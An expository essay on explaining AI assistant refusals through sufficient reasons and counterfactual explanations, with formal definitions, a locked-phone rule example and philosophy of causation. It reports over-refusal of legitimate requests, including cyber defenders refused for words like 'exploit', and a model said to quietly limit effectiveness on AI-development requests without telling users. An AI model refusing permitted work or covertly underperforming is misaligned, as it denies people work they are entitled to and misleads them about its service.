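# Explaining AI refusals by sufficient reasons or by what would change the decision

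## Refusals and the question why

A refusal is a response in which an AI assistant declines all or part of a request. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse requests for help with weapons, break-ins and fraud, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones. In either case, the user may want to know why, just as a loan applicant may want to know why a bank turned them down with the help of a model.

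An explanation of a refusal can take two forms. The first is a set of facts about the case that was enough to produce the decision, whatever else was true. The second is a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. People mix the two in conversation, often in the same sentence, but they differ in what a refused person can do with them and in what a dishonest person can do with them.

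### Where refusals come from

Models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the requested material anyway, or agree to help and then don't supply it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classified responses by what they delivered, not what they announced. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and sorted the 3,200 results by whether they contained all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none. The models delivered everything in 17% of cases and a part in 4%. In 77% they returned a message that did not comply, and in the last 2% the researchers got only an error, which showed that a safety filter had blocked the request.

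As that 2% shows, a refusal can come from something other than the model the user is talking to. But the most familiar source is the model's own training. A developer starts with a model that will continue almost any text and trains it further until it declines certain kinds of request. Developers differ in what they train for. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025 alongside GPT-5, describes a move away from teaching models to refuse, towards teaching them to help as far as safety limits allow.

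An operator, a business that builds a product on somebody else's model, can also cause a refusal through its instructions. A bank's customer-service assistant may decline to discuss recipes because the bank told it to keep to banking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks operators' instructions above the user's and below OpenAI's own, and notes that users may be unaware of them. OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking, called the chain of command, fundamentally the same. A user can therefore be refused because of instructions they cannot read.

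Some refusals come from classifiers, smaller AI systems separate from the main model that read the conversation and flag certain kinds of content. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists these refusals separately from those by the model itself. When a classifier stops a response, the programmer's software receives a stop signal, a policy category such as "cyber", and a one-line explanation, for instance that the request "could enable cyber harm". Anthropic advises programmers to write their own friendly message for users, who may therefore read a message written by someone who never saw the request.

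In Anthropic's own apps, a flag often leads to a switch of model. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Opus 5.5 as potentially dangerous, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead, with a notice and a label. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. Such a switch is a borderline case of refusal, because the user gets an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they chose.

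Suppose that user now asks why. Opus 5 writes the reply but had no part in the decision, so it can only guess at the classifier's grounds unless the company provides them. The same is true, though less obvious, whenever a filter blocks a request and the assistant then explains the block in its own voice.

Sometimes a user has no visible refusal to ask about. Anthropic stated in the technical document for its model Fable 5 that the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded the outcry over this policy. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised and said it would make those safeguards visible.

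### False refusals and the case for caution

A false refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request. Researchers also call the tendency to refuse such requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is an ordinary way for a programmer to ask how to stop a running program but shares most of its words with a question about killing a snake. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts of this sort for XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, and identified oversensitivity to particular words as a main cause of false refusals. A later collection, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts, according to the review of earlier work in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

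People doing real work run into the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

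The models refused 21.8% of student requests that included a justification such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of those that didn't. That gap proves little on its own, since people may justify themselves mainly when they are asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded the requests to remove the justification, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to link claims of permission with attackers, who often make them falsely. For some of the students, leaving out an honest statement may have been enough to change the decision. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports a similar effect for claims of legal authority, in small models that organisations run on their own machines.

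Developers deliberately accept some false refusals because they often cannot tell a harmless request from a harmful one by its words. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a show, doing a school project or building explosives. Telling them apart is even harder in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

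Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so it launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The blocked queries included what it calls a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, though some margin remains. Whether a margin is justified depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, so the reasons for a wide margin around dangerous pathogens don't support one around Python processes.

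Anthropic illustrates the update with a picture that has benign requests on the left, harmful ones on the right, and a line between them where the classifier starts to block. The update moved the line to the right. This line is a decision boundary, which separates the cases a model decides one way from those it decides the other way. Real boundaries are far less tidy. They can be pictured in a space that holds every possible request, with requests of similar meaning close together. Training produces the boundary, and nobody draws it by hand. Even a classifier trained on written rules follows them only as well as it learned them.

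Campbell and colleagues found traces of a boundary of this kind. They converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked at its ten nearest neighbours. Among the neighbours of refused requests, 32.7% had also been refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of answered requests. A defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart is close in both meaning and vocabulary to an attacker's request for malware that does. The model's boundary lies somewhere near these requests, and neither the defender nor the attacker can see where.

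### Decisions about people

A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person, such as a decision about credit, work, benefits or care. A lender may use a model to score loan applicants, an employer to sift CVs, and a public agency to choose which claims to investigate. Sometimes the model's output determines the decision, and sometimes an official uses it as advice.

Consequential decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, differ from an assistant's refusal in ways that affect what a good explanation looks like. When an assistant refuses a request, the user can reword it in seconds or take it to another assistant. The user often loses little, though a team under attack might lose more. A consequential decision depends on facts about the person, such as their income, work history or medical record, and a borrower cannot change three years of missed payments by rewording an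 application. A lender also usually knows who the applicant is and has documents to prove it, whereas an assistant mostly deals with strangers whose claims it cannot check.

AI refusals also differ from loan denials in what is withheld. A lender withholds money, so it can tell an applicant that their debts were too high without giving them the loan. An assistant often withholds information, and explaining too precisely which detail made a set of instructions dangerous may reveal part of those instructions.

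Still, the two people who hear "no" are in much the same position. A model has placed their case on the unfavorable side of a boundary they cannot inspect. They want to know whether it made a mistake, whether to object, and whether they can do anything to get a better result. Both kinds of explanation can help answer these questions, but in different ways, as a small example shows.

### One refusal, two answers

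In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant for working steps to unlock someone else's phone. The user has no verified permission from the owner. The assistant refuses, and the user asks why.

The assistant might reply, "You asked for working steps to open a locked phone, it belongs to someone else, and you have no verified permission from the owner. Whenever all of that is true, I refuse." This reply gives a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Given those facts, the make of the phone, the user's politeness, and the story about a sister who forgot her code don't change the decision.

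Or it might reply, "If you had verified permission from the owner, I would have given you the steps." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the case that would have led to a different decision. The same refusal has other counterfactual explanations, since the assistant might also have helped if the phone had belonged to the user or if the user had asked how phone locks work in general.

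Both replies mention permission, but the user learns different things from them. The first lets the user predict that a better story won't help and that a friend with another brand of phone would also be refused. The user still can't be sure that changing any one of the listed facts would lead to a yes, because another rule might require a refusal. The second shows the user one way to get a yes, but not whether the brand or the story contributed to the refusal. The first reply describes a region that lies entirely on the refusing side of the boundary, and the second identifies a point on the other side. Both ideas have exact definitions, which make the difference clearer.

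The word "verified" matters in both replies because anyone can type that the owner said it was fine. Some developers have begun to ask for proof. Anthropic, for example, runs verification programmes through which security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions. An ordinary chat about a phone may offer no such check, in which case the second reply could be true and still describe a condition that the user cannot meet.

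Who writes the reply also matters. A self-explanation is a model's own written explanation of its decision, and most of the reasons users see in refusals are brief self-explanations. When Li and colleagues classified their models' refusals, 70% contained reasons based on ethics, harm or law, 6% cited the developer's rules, 1% cited a lack of ability, and 23% contained no reason. A self-explanation is new text that can be wrong about the process it describes, and users can seldom check it against that process. Some models reason in writing before they answer, but OpenAI hides that text, though it may show summaries, and Anthropic blocks attempts to extract it word for word, though users may still ask Claude why it did something. If a filter stopped the request about the phone, the assistant's reply is not a self-explanation, because it describes another system's decision.

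Four tests help in choosing between the two replies. Usefulness is how much a reply helps the user understand the refusal, contest it or find a legitimate way to get what they need. Leakage is information in an explanation that helps someone get what the refusal was meant to withhold. A thief with a stolen phone would read the same explanation as a worried brother. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what drives the model's decision, regardless of how sensible it sounds. Ease of checking is how much work an outsider must do to find out whether the reply is true. One trial with a verified permission would test the second reply, but the first is a claim about every brand of phone and every story a user might tell.

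## Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals defined

The exact definitions treat a model as a function. A case $x$ is a list of features with values, such as "phone belongs to someone else: yes" or "income: €50,000". A decision function $f$ maps every possible case to a decision $f(x)$. A credit-scoring model's input is much like this list, but a chat assistant's input is text, so the definitions fit a chat assistant only approximately.

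### The definitions

Choose a set $S$ of features and write $\bar S$ for all the others. Let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be a mixed case with the values of $x$ on $S$ and the values of some other case $z$ everywhere else. In this notation, which Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision on $x$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every case } z.$$

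A set of facts $S$ is a sufficient reason for a decision if, as long as the facts in $S$ stay the same, the decision does too, however the other facts vary. The complete list of facts is always sufficient, but it makes a useless explanation. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its facts would make it insufficient.

A counterfactual explanation starts from a change set, a set of features whose values could change so as to reverse the decision while the rest of the case stays fixed:

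$$f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some case } z.$$

A change set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a change set. The important difference between the two formulas is that the one for sufficient reasons has "every" and the one for change sets has "some". A single exception is therefore enough to refute a sufficient reason, while a single example that changes the decision is enough to establish a change set.

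A change set names the features to change but not their new values. With yes/no features that makes no difference, since each has only one other value. With income it does. "Your income" is a change set, and "an income of €100,000 instead of €50,000" is a counterfactual explanation. The usual way to choose the new values is to look for the closest case that gets a different decision:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \, d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

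where $d$ is a measure of distance between cases. The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis held that "if P had been so, Q would have been so" is true when Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which P holds. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, turn this into mathematics by treating each possible case as a world and distance between cases as similarity.

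If distance is just the number of changed features, the closest counterfactual changes exactly the features in a smallest change set. Once features come in different units, someone has to decide what counts as close. For example, it isn't obvious whether €5,000 more income is a bigger change than one more year in the same job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this a key challenge, because the scales of different features rarely map onto each other. *GeCo* (2021), which describes a system for finding counterfactuals quickly, uses a weighted mix of distances, including the number of features changed, and someone must choose the weights. Two people who query the same model about the same applicant can therefore report different "closest" changes and both be correct. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017)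 makes the choice of distance depend on the circumstances and argues that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative to a person than one ideal one.

According to *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025), a minimal sufficient reason is the same as an "abductive explanation" or "PI-explanation", and researchers have called a minimal change set a "contrastive explanation", a "counterfactual explanation" and a "necessary reason".

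### The locked phone as a rule

Suppose that the assistant in the locked-phone example follows a fixed rule over four yes/no features:

- A: the user asks for working steps
- B: the phone is another person's
- C: permission is verified
- D: the user has stated an intent to harm

The assistant refuses if (A and B and not C) or D. In symbols,

$$\text{refuse} \iff (A \wedge B \wedge \neg C) \vee D.$$

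There are 16 possible cases. The assistant refuses the eight in which D is true, plus the one in which the user wants working steps for another person's phone, has no verified permission and has stated no intent to harm. It answers the other seven.

The original request was that ninth refusal, with A=1, B=1, C=0 and D=0. Its only minimal sufficient reason is {A, B, not C}. With those three facts fixed, the assistant refuses whatever the value of D. All three are needed, because if any of them could vary, the assistant would answer some harmless request. The absence of a threat (D=0) is not included because it never helps to produce a refusal.

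The minimal change sets are {A}, {B} and {C}, which correspond to the three counterfactual explanations already given for this refusal. Each changes one feature, so they tie if distance is the number of changed features. If distance also reflected effort, asking a general question would presumably be a smaller change than buying the phone.

The explanation "if permission had been verified, I would have helped" is true only if D stays at 0, a condition it doesn't state. Asher and colleagues therefore call counterfactual explanations partial and local, because they omit necessary conditions and are reliable only for the case at hand. A user who obtained permission and then threatened the owner would get another refusal. The sufficient reason omits no such condition.

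Now suppose the user did threaten the owner in the original message, so D=1 and the other three facts are as before. There are two minimal sufficient reasons, {D} and {A, B, not C}. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning that two or more separate sufficient reasons hold at once. No single change reverses it, because removing the threat leaves {A, B, not C} in place, and changing A, B or C leaves the threat. The minimal change sets are {D, A}, {D, B} and {D, C}.

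The same case shows two senses of "minimal". {D} is the smallest sufficient reason, with one member. {A, B, not C} has three members, but it is still minimal in the sense that removing any one of them would leave it insufficient.

Under the but-for test, a familiar test of causation, a fact is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. In the message with the threat, no single fact passes this test, so the refusal seems to have no cause. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, apply a weaker test, "actual cause", to model outputs. A fact passes if changing it would change the output under some other setting of the remaining features. The threat passes because the refusal would depend on it if permission were verified. The missing permission also passes because the refusal would depend on it if there were no threat.

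### How each form determines the other

In both phone cases, every minimal change set contains a member of every sufficient reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is true in general, building on 1980s work on fault diagnosis. The proof combines the facts of the case with the false claim that the model decided differently, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient reason is a minimal group of facts that still contradicts the claim, and a minimal change set is a minimal group of facts whose withdrawal removes the contradiction.

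The proof starts from the two formulas, which imply that $S$ is a change set exactly when the facts outside $S$ are not a sufficient reason. If those facts guarantee the decision, no change inside $S$ can reverse it. If they don't, some change inside $S$ will.

If $T$ is a sufficient reason, any change that keeps all of $T$ leaves the decision unchanged, so every change set must include at least one member of $T$. Conversely, if $S$ includes a member of every sufficient reason, the facts outside $S$ cannot be a sufficient reason, because they contain no member of $S$. So $S$ must be a change set.

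A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each set in the collection. The minimal change sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. Someone with the full list of either kind can work out the full list of the other.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small model that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for any long item. For short items, it predicts "reads" if the thread is new, or if the thread is a follow-up by a known author. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, they name {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient reason for "reads". But {short, known author} is also sufficient, since such an item gets "reads" in either kind of thread. The duality can catch this mistake, because the minimal change sets are {length} and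 {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}, correspond to both reasons.

In that example the two sufficient reasons overlap, so one change, lengthening the item, is still enough to make both fail. In general, changing a single feature can reverse a decision only if that feature belongs to every minimal sufficient reason. If a refusal has several minimal sufficient reasons with no facts in common, every counterfactual explanation must change something in each of them. Three such reasons of three facts each give 27 minimal change sets, each with three changes. Each additional reason of this kind therefore lengthens the counterfactual explanation, but does not lengthen an explanation that gives a single sufficient reason.

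*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the related result that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal change set. The complete lists of the two kinds of explanation therefore contain the same features. But a person usually hears only one explanation, and a single sufficient reason can contain different features from a single change set.

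Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000. She would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000, or if she had been a man with the same salary. The bank can truthfully give the counterfactual about income and leave out the one about sex. But changing her sex alone would reverse the decision, so by the duality every sufficient reason must include it.

One explanation can also combine both forms. Geibinger and colleagues define an answer to "why P and not Q?" as having three parts: a shared context, a fact that together with the context guarantees P, and a contrasting fact that together with the context guarantees Q. They look for the shortest such answer and, among equally short ones, the one with the most shared context. For the original phone request, one solution has "working steps, another person's phone, no stated intent to harm" as the context.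 Given that context, "no verified permission" guarantees a refusal, while "verified permission" guarantees an answer. This explanation includes the condition about threats that the plain counterfactual left out.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

For a complicated model, one odd exception anywhere disqualifies a set of facts as a sufficient reason, so strict sufficient reasons can become long and uninformative. Bassan and colleagues describe a looser version in which the guarantee holds with a probability of at least $\delta$, when the other features come from some distribution $\mathcal D$ of cases:

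$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \geq \delta.$$

Suppose that all 16 phone cases are equally likely. "Working steps" and "another person's phone" together lead to refusal in three cases out of four. If $\delta$ is 75%, the explanation can therefore give only these two facts and omit the missing permission, which may be the only fact the user could change.

Adding a true fact to an explanation can also lower its degree of sufficiency, although a strict sufficient reason always remains sufficient when facts are added. In the phone example, the assistant refuses 9 of the 16 cases overall (56%) but only 1 of the 8 without a threat (12.5%). Adding the true statement "the user made no threat" to an explanation of the original refusal would therefore lower its degree of sufficiency.

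Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two measures for any condition $c$ that a case may meet and any decision $y$:

$$PS(c,y) = P\big(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1\big), \qquad PN(c,y) = P\big(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases meeting the condition that also get the decision. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases getting the decision that also meet the condition. Statisticians call these precision and recall. If the 16 phone cases are equally likely, the values for a refusal are as follows.

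| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent to harm | 8/8 | 8/9 |
| Working steps, another's phone, no verified permission | 2/2 | 2/9 |
| No verified permission, alone | 5/8 | 5/9 |

The necessity figures depend heavily on which requests people make. If 1,000 real requests included 10 with a threat, 20 that met the three phone conditions and none with both, the threat's necessity would fall from 8/9 to 1/3 and the phone conditions' necessity would rise from 2/9 to 2/3. Both would still have a sufficiency of 1, because each guarantees refusal whatever the mix of requests.

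Watson and colleagues also search for conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and have no preferable alternative. "Preferable" may mean shorter or easier to bring about. In this scheme, a counterfactual explanation is the condition easiest to bring about among those sufficient for the opposite decision.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier defined probabilities with the same names and a different meaning. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set them out for a possible cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. His probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred:

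$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\, Y = \text{true}), \qquad PS = P(Y_{x} = \text{true} \mid X = \text{false},\, Y = \text{false}).$$

The subscripts denote interventions, so $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome after someone sets $X$ to false and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. Let $X$ be the lack of verified permission and $Y$ a refusal, with the 16 cases again equally likely. Five refusals lack verified permission, and verifying it would reverse only one, since the other four involve a threat. Pearl's PN is therefore 1/5, whereas Watson and colleagues' PN for the same condition was 5/9. Four cases have verified permission and get an answer, and removing permission would turn one of them into a refusal, so Pearl's PS is 1/4.

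Watson and colleagues measure how often a fact and a decision go together, while Pearl measures how often changing the fact would change the decision. Watson and colleagues show that, with the right set of cases, Pearl's necessity equals their *sufficiency* measure, applied to the fact's absence and the opposite decision. Pearl's version is the relevant one for a refused user who wants to know whether permission would have helped.

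It is also harder to measure from outside. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone do not determine these quantities. Someone observing the phone assistant would see it refuse in 5/8 of cases without permission and 4/8 of cases with it. Even if permission were assigned as if at random, those rates would only bound PN between 1/5 and 4/5.

The answer narrows to exactly 1/5 if permission never turns an answer into a refusal. That is true of the phone rule, but it isn't a safe assumption for real assistants, at least where permission is only asserted. In Campbell and colleagues' study of cyber-defence requests, removing statements of justification lowered the refusal rate. Someone who can rerun the model with one fact changed can find out more directly.

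### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start with nine properties, or axioms, that a method for producing counterfactual explanations might have, and work out which of them a single method can satisfy together.

Three general axioms require the method to always return at least one explanation (Success), never return an empty one (Non-Triviality), and give the same explanations for all cases with the same decision (Equivalence). Three others restrict what explanations can contain. Feasibility allows only facts already in the case, Coreness allows only facts found in every case with that decision, and Novelty allows only facts the case doesn't yet have. The last three specify when the stated change must reverse the decision. Weak Validity requires the new facts to reverse it in this case, while Strong Validity requires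 them to reverse it in every case that contains them. Sceptical Validity applies to existing facts and requires that replacing all of them reverses the decision, whatever the new values are.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible. Some of the proofs are almost immediate. For example, Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity conflict because inserting facts that a case already has changes nothing. The conflict between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity matters more in practice. In the phone example, every answered case lacks a threat. The original request already lacked one, so "no threat" isn't a new fact, and without it no set of new facts guarantees an answer. No method can therefore always give an explanation that contains only new facts and works in all circumstances.

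The compatible combinations yield five types of counterfactual, which Amgoud and Cooper divide into "necessary reasons" and "sufficient reasons". These names are a trap. Their necessary reasons have the form "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different". Their sufficient reasons have the form "if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different", and so they are sufficient for *avoiding* the decision. A sufficient reason in the ordinary sense, which guarantees the decision the model actually made, is not among the five. In the phone rule the types look like this:

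| Amgoud and Cooper's type | Content | Example for the phone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Facts that every case with the decision has | None for refusals; "no threat" for answers |
| Local necessary | Facts of this case whose replacement always reverses the decision | Original request: the lack of verified permission |
| Global sufficient | Facts that rule out the decision in any case that has them | Verified permission and no threat |
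| Sceptical sufficient | Facts new to this case that rule out the decision in any case that has them | None for the original request; with the threat, "no threat and verified permission" |
| Credulous sufficient | Facts new to this case that reverse the decision here | Original request: verified permission |

According to Amgoud and Cooper, almost all existing methods produce the credulous type. The assistant that replies "if you had verified permission, I would have given you the steps" does too. Its reply is true of the original request but false of the one with a threat. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because these are shorter and cover many possible changes at once. They base this on earlier findings that people like concise explanations, not on a test of the five types.

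The word "necessary" has another meaning in this literature. Darwiche and Hirth, whose work Amgoud and Cooper discuss, use "necessary reason" for the facts that all the sufficient reasons share. For the original phone request, the necessary reason is {A, B, not C}. For the request with the threat, it is empty, so the user can't learn from it how to change the outcome.

### How hard each form is to compute

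Confirming a proposed counterfactual takes one run of the model, while confirming that {A, B, not C} is a sufficient reason takes two, one with a threat and one without. If the model had 40 yes/no features and the reason fixed three of them, there would be 2³⁷ combinations of the rest to check, about 137 billion. Software can often avoid checking them all by reasoning about the model's structure, but in the worst case the problem is still hard.

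Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made the comparison precise for models with yes/no features.

| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest change set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
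| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it is quick to check a counterexample but not to confirm that none exists. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder, and would stay hard even with an instant solver for NP-complete problems.

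In these results, counterfactuals are never harder than sufficient reasons, and they are easier for trees and neural networks. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute the complete list of minimal change sets for a decision tree in polynomial time, but not the complete list of minimal sufficient reasons. However, Amgoud and Cooper show that when the model is a known logical formula, checking that a change reverses the decision is easy, but checking that no smaller change would do so is coNP-complete.

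A minimal sufficient reason is simpler to find than the smallest one. A program can start with all the facts of the case and drop them one at a time, restoring a fact only if the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision. When a refusal is overdetermined, the result depends on the order in which facts are dropped. For the phone request with the threat, dropping the threat first leaves {A, B, not C}, while dropping "working steps" first eventually leaves only the threat. Two correct programs could therefore give the same user quite different explanations.

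This shortcut fails for the probabilistic version because adding or removing facts can raise or lower the probability. Bassan and colleagues report that finding even a minimal probabilistic reason for one case is NP-hard for decision trees, the models people usually consider easiest to understand. All these results concern worst cases, and particular models may be much more tractable.

### Text has no fixed features

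The four phone features are convenient because someone has already defined them. A real conversation comes only as words. If each word is a feature, a 20-word message with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but a strict sufficient reason would have to hold across all of them.

Watson and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. To test which words mattered, they replaced words with "plate" rather than the standard placeholder for an unknown word, which the model treated as positive. They found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" reversed it. Another filler word could have given different results.

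For spam emails, they used about ten parts of each message as features, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. They regard this kind of simplification as an advantage, since people can't follow an explanation with hundreds of terms. They also argue that methods that explain a model from the outside are unlikely to help much where the data has no short and intelligible description.

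The phone features are a similar simplification, which causes two problems. First, a person or another model must read the conversation and judge whether, for example, the user has "stated an intent to harm", and may judge wrongly. Second, explanations can include only the listed features. If an assistant reacts to the word "exploit", as the models in the cyber-defence study seemed to, an explanation in terms of A, B, C and D won't show it. Two messages with the same values on all four features may then get different responses, in which case the decision isn't strictly a function of those features.

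This weakens the two forms in different ways. "Whenever all of that is true, I refuse" becomes a claim about most wordings, so the best available sufficient reason is probabilistic and depends on a chosen distribution of messages. A counterfactual explanation still needs only one altered message that gets an answer. But there are many ways to write verified permission into a conversation, and each also changes the vocabulary, length and tone. If the altered message gets an answer, the cause may be the permission or one of these other changes.

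## Cases where each kind of explanation misleads

A sufficient reason or a counterfactual explanation can be true, and even minimal, and still mislead the listener about why a decision came out as it did. Philosophers of science collected such cases long before chat assistants existed, while debating what it takes to explain an event. That debate also produced the main arguments for each kind of explanation.

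### The argument for counterfactuals

The case for counterfactual explanations rests on three premises:

1. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. An answer to that question has to name something that made the difference.
3. Causes make a difference: without them, the effect would not have happened.

If all this is right, the best answer to "why did you refuse?" names a change that would have led to help.

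The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, and a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing food. They don't disagree, because the peasant is asking why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the official is asking why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil. A user's question about a refusal can have a foil too. If a user asks why the assistant refused today after helping yesterday, "you had no verified permission" doesn't answer the question unless the user had that permission yesterday.

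Not every why-question has a foil, though. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, distinguishes plain why-questions, which ask for any information about an event's causes, from contrastive ones. A chance event has causes, so a plain question about it has an answer. But nothing explains why chance produced one outcome rather than the other, since the same history could have led to either. The same is true of chat assistants, which usually generate their words partly at random. If a borderline request gets a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, no fact about the request explains the difference. One can still ask a weaker contrastive question, why a refusal was likely rather than unlikely. Lewis allows for causes that would help answer it, those without which the effect would have been much less probable.

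Philosophers also disagree about what counts as making the difference. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. So Lewis looks for a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test but wouldn't explain the choice. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference, a cause on one side with no counterpart on the other. Suppose a lender turns down one of two applicants who have each missed three payments. The missed payments may have contributed to the refusal, but they don't explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than the other.

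Some people who ask why want to know whether the outcome had to happen, and a difference-maker alone doesn't tell them. Lipton accepts this aim as legitimate but argues that a contrast comes close to meeting it. The question holds fixed everything the two situations share, so the difference is enough to settle the outcome against that background. He calls this "sufficiency on the cheap", since nobody has to list the background.

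The premise about causes comes from *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), which revived David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect "never had existed". The best-known difficulty with this premise is that some causes have a backup, so the effect would occur even without them. AI systems with several layers of safeguards produce this situation, as a case below shows.

### The argument for sufficient reasons

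The rival argument is based on the premises that, for fairness, a reason for a decision should support the same decision in every like case, and that a cause is often part of a condition that is sufficient for its effect. An explanation that gives the whole sufficient condition would therefore show which cases count as alike and include the cause.

Asher and colleagues give an example that supports the fairness premise. Two people earn €50,000, one starting a promising career and the other retired on a fixed income. "With €100,000 you would have got the loan" might be the right explanation for the retired person but not for the other. A refused applicant could test a sufficient reason by looking for someone who shares the listed facts but got the loan.

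A bank could refuse every woman who earns €50,000 and still be consistent. Treating like cases alike has little value if the standard for which cases count as alike is bad, but a full sufficient reason would at least reveal that standard.

The premise about causes comes from Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965). In Mackie's example, investigators conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together with the short-circuit, those conditions were sufficient, but without it they would not have been. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a larger condition that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In the locked-phone rule, the lack of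 verified permission is an INUS condition of the refusal.

Mackie's account gives less support to sufficient reasons than it first seems to. The fire investigators name one part of the sufficient condition, and Mackie stresses that they need not be able to list the rest. According to the course notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie's later book treated a counterfactual as central to our idea of cause, namely that in the circumstances the effect would not have occurred without the cause. A defender of sufficient reasons can answer that whoever wrote an assistant's rules is better placed than a fire investigator to list the other conditions. This is a good answer for a system that actually applies written rules, but a weaker one for a model whose behaviour came from training.

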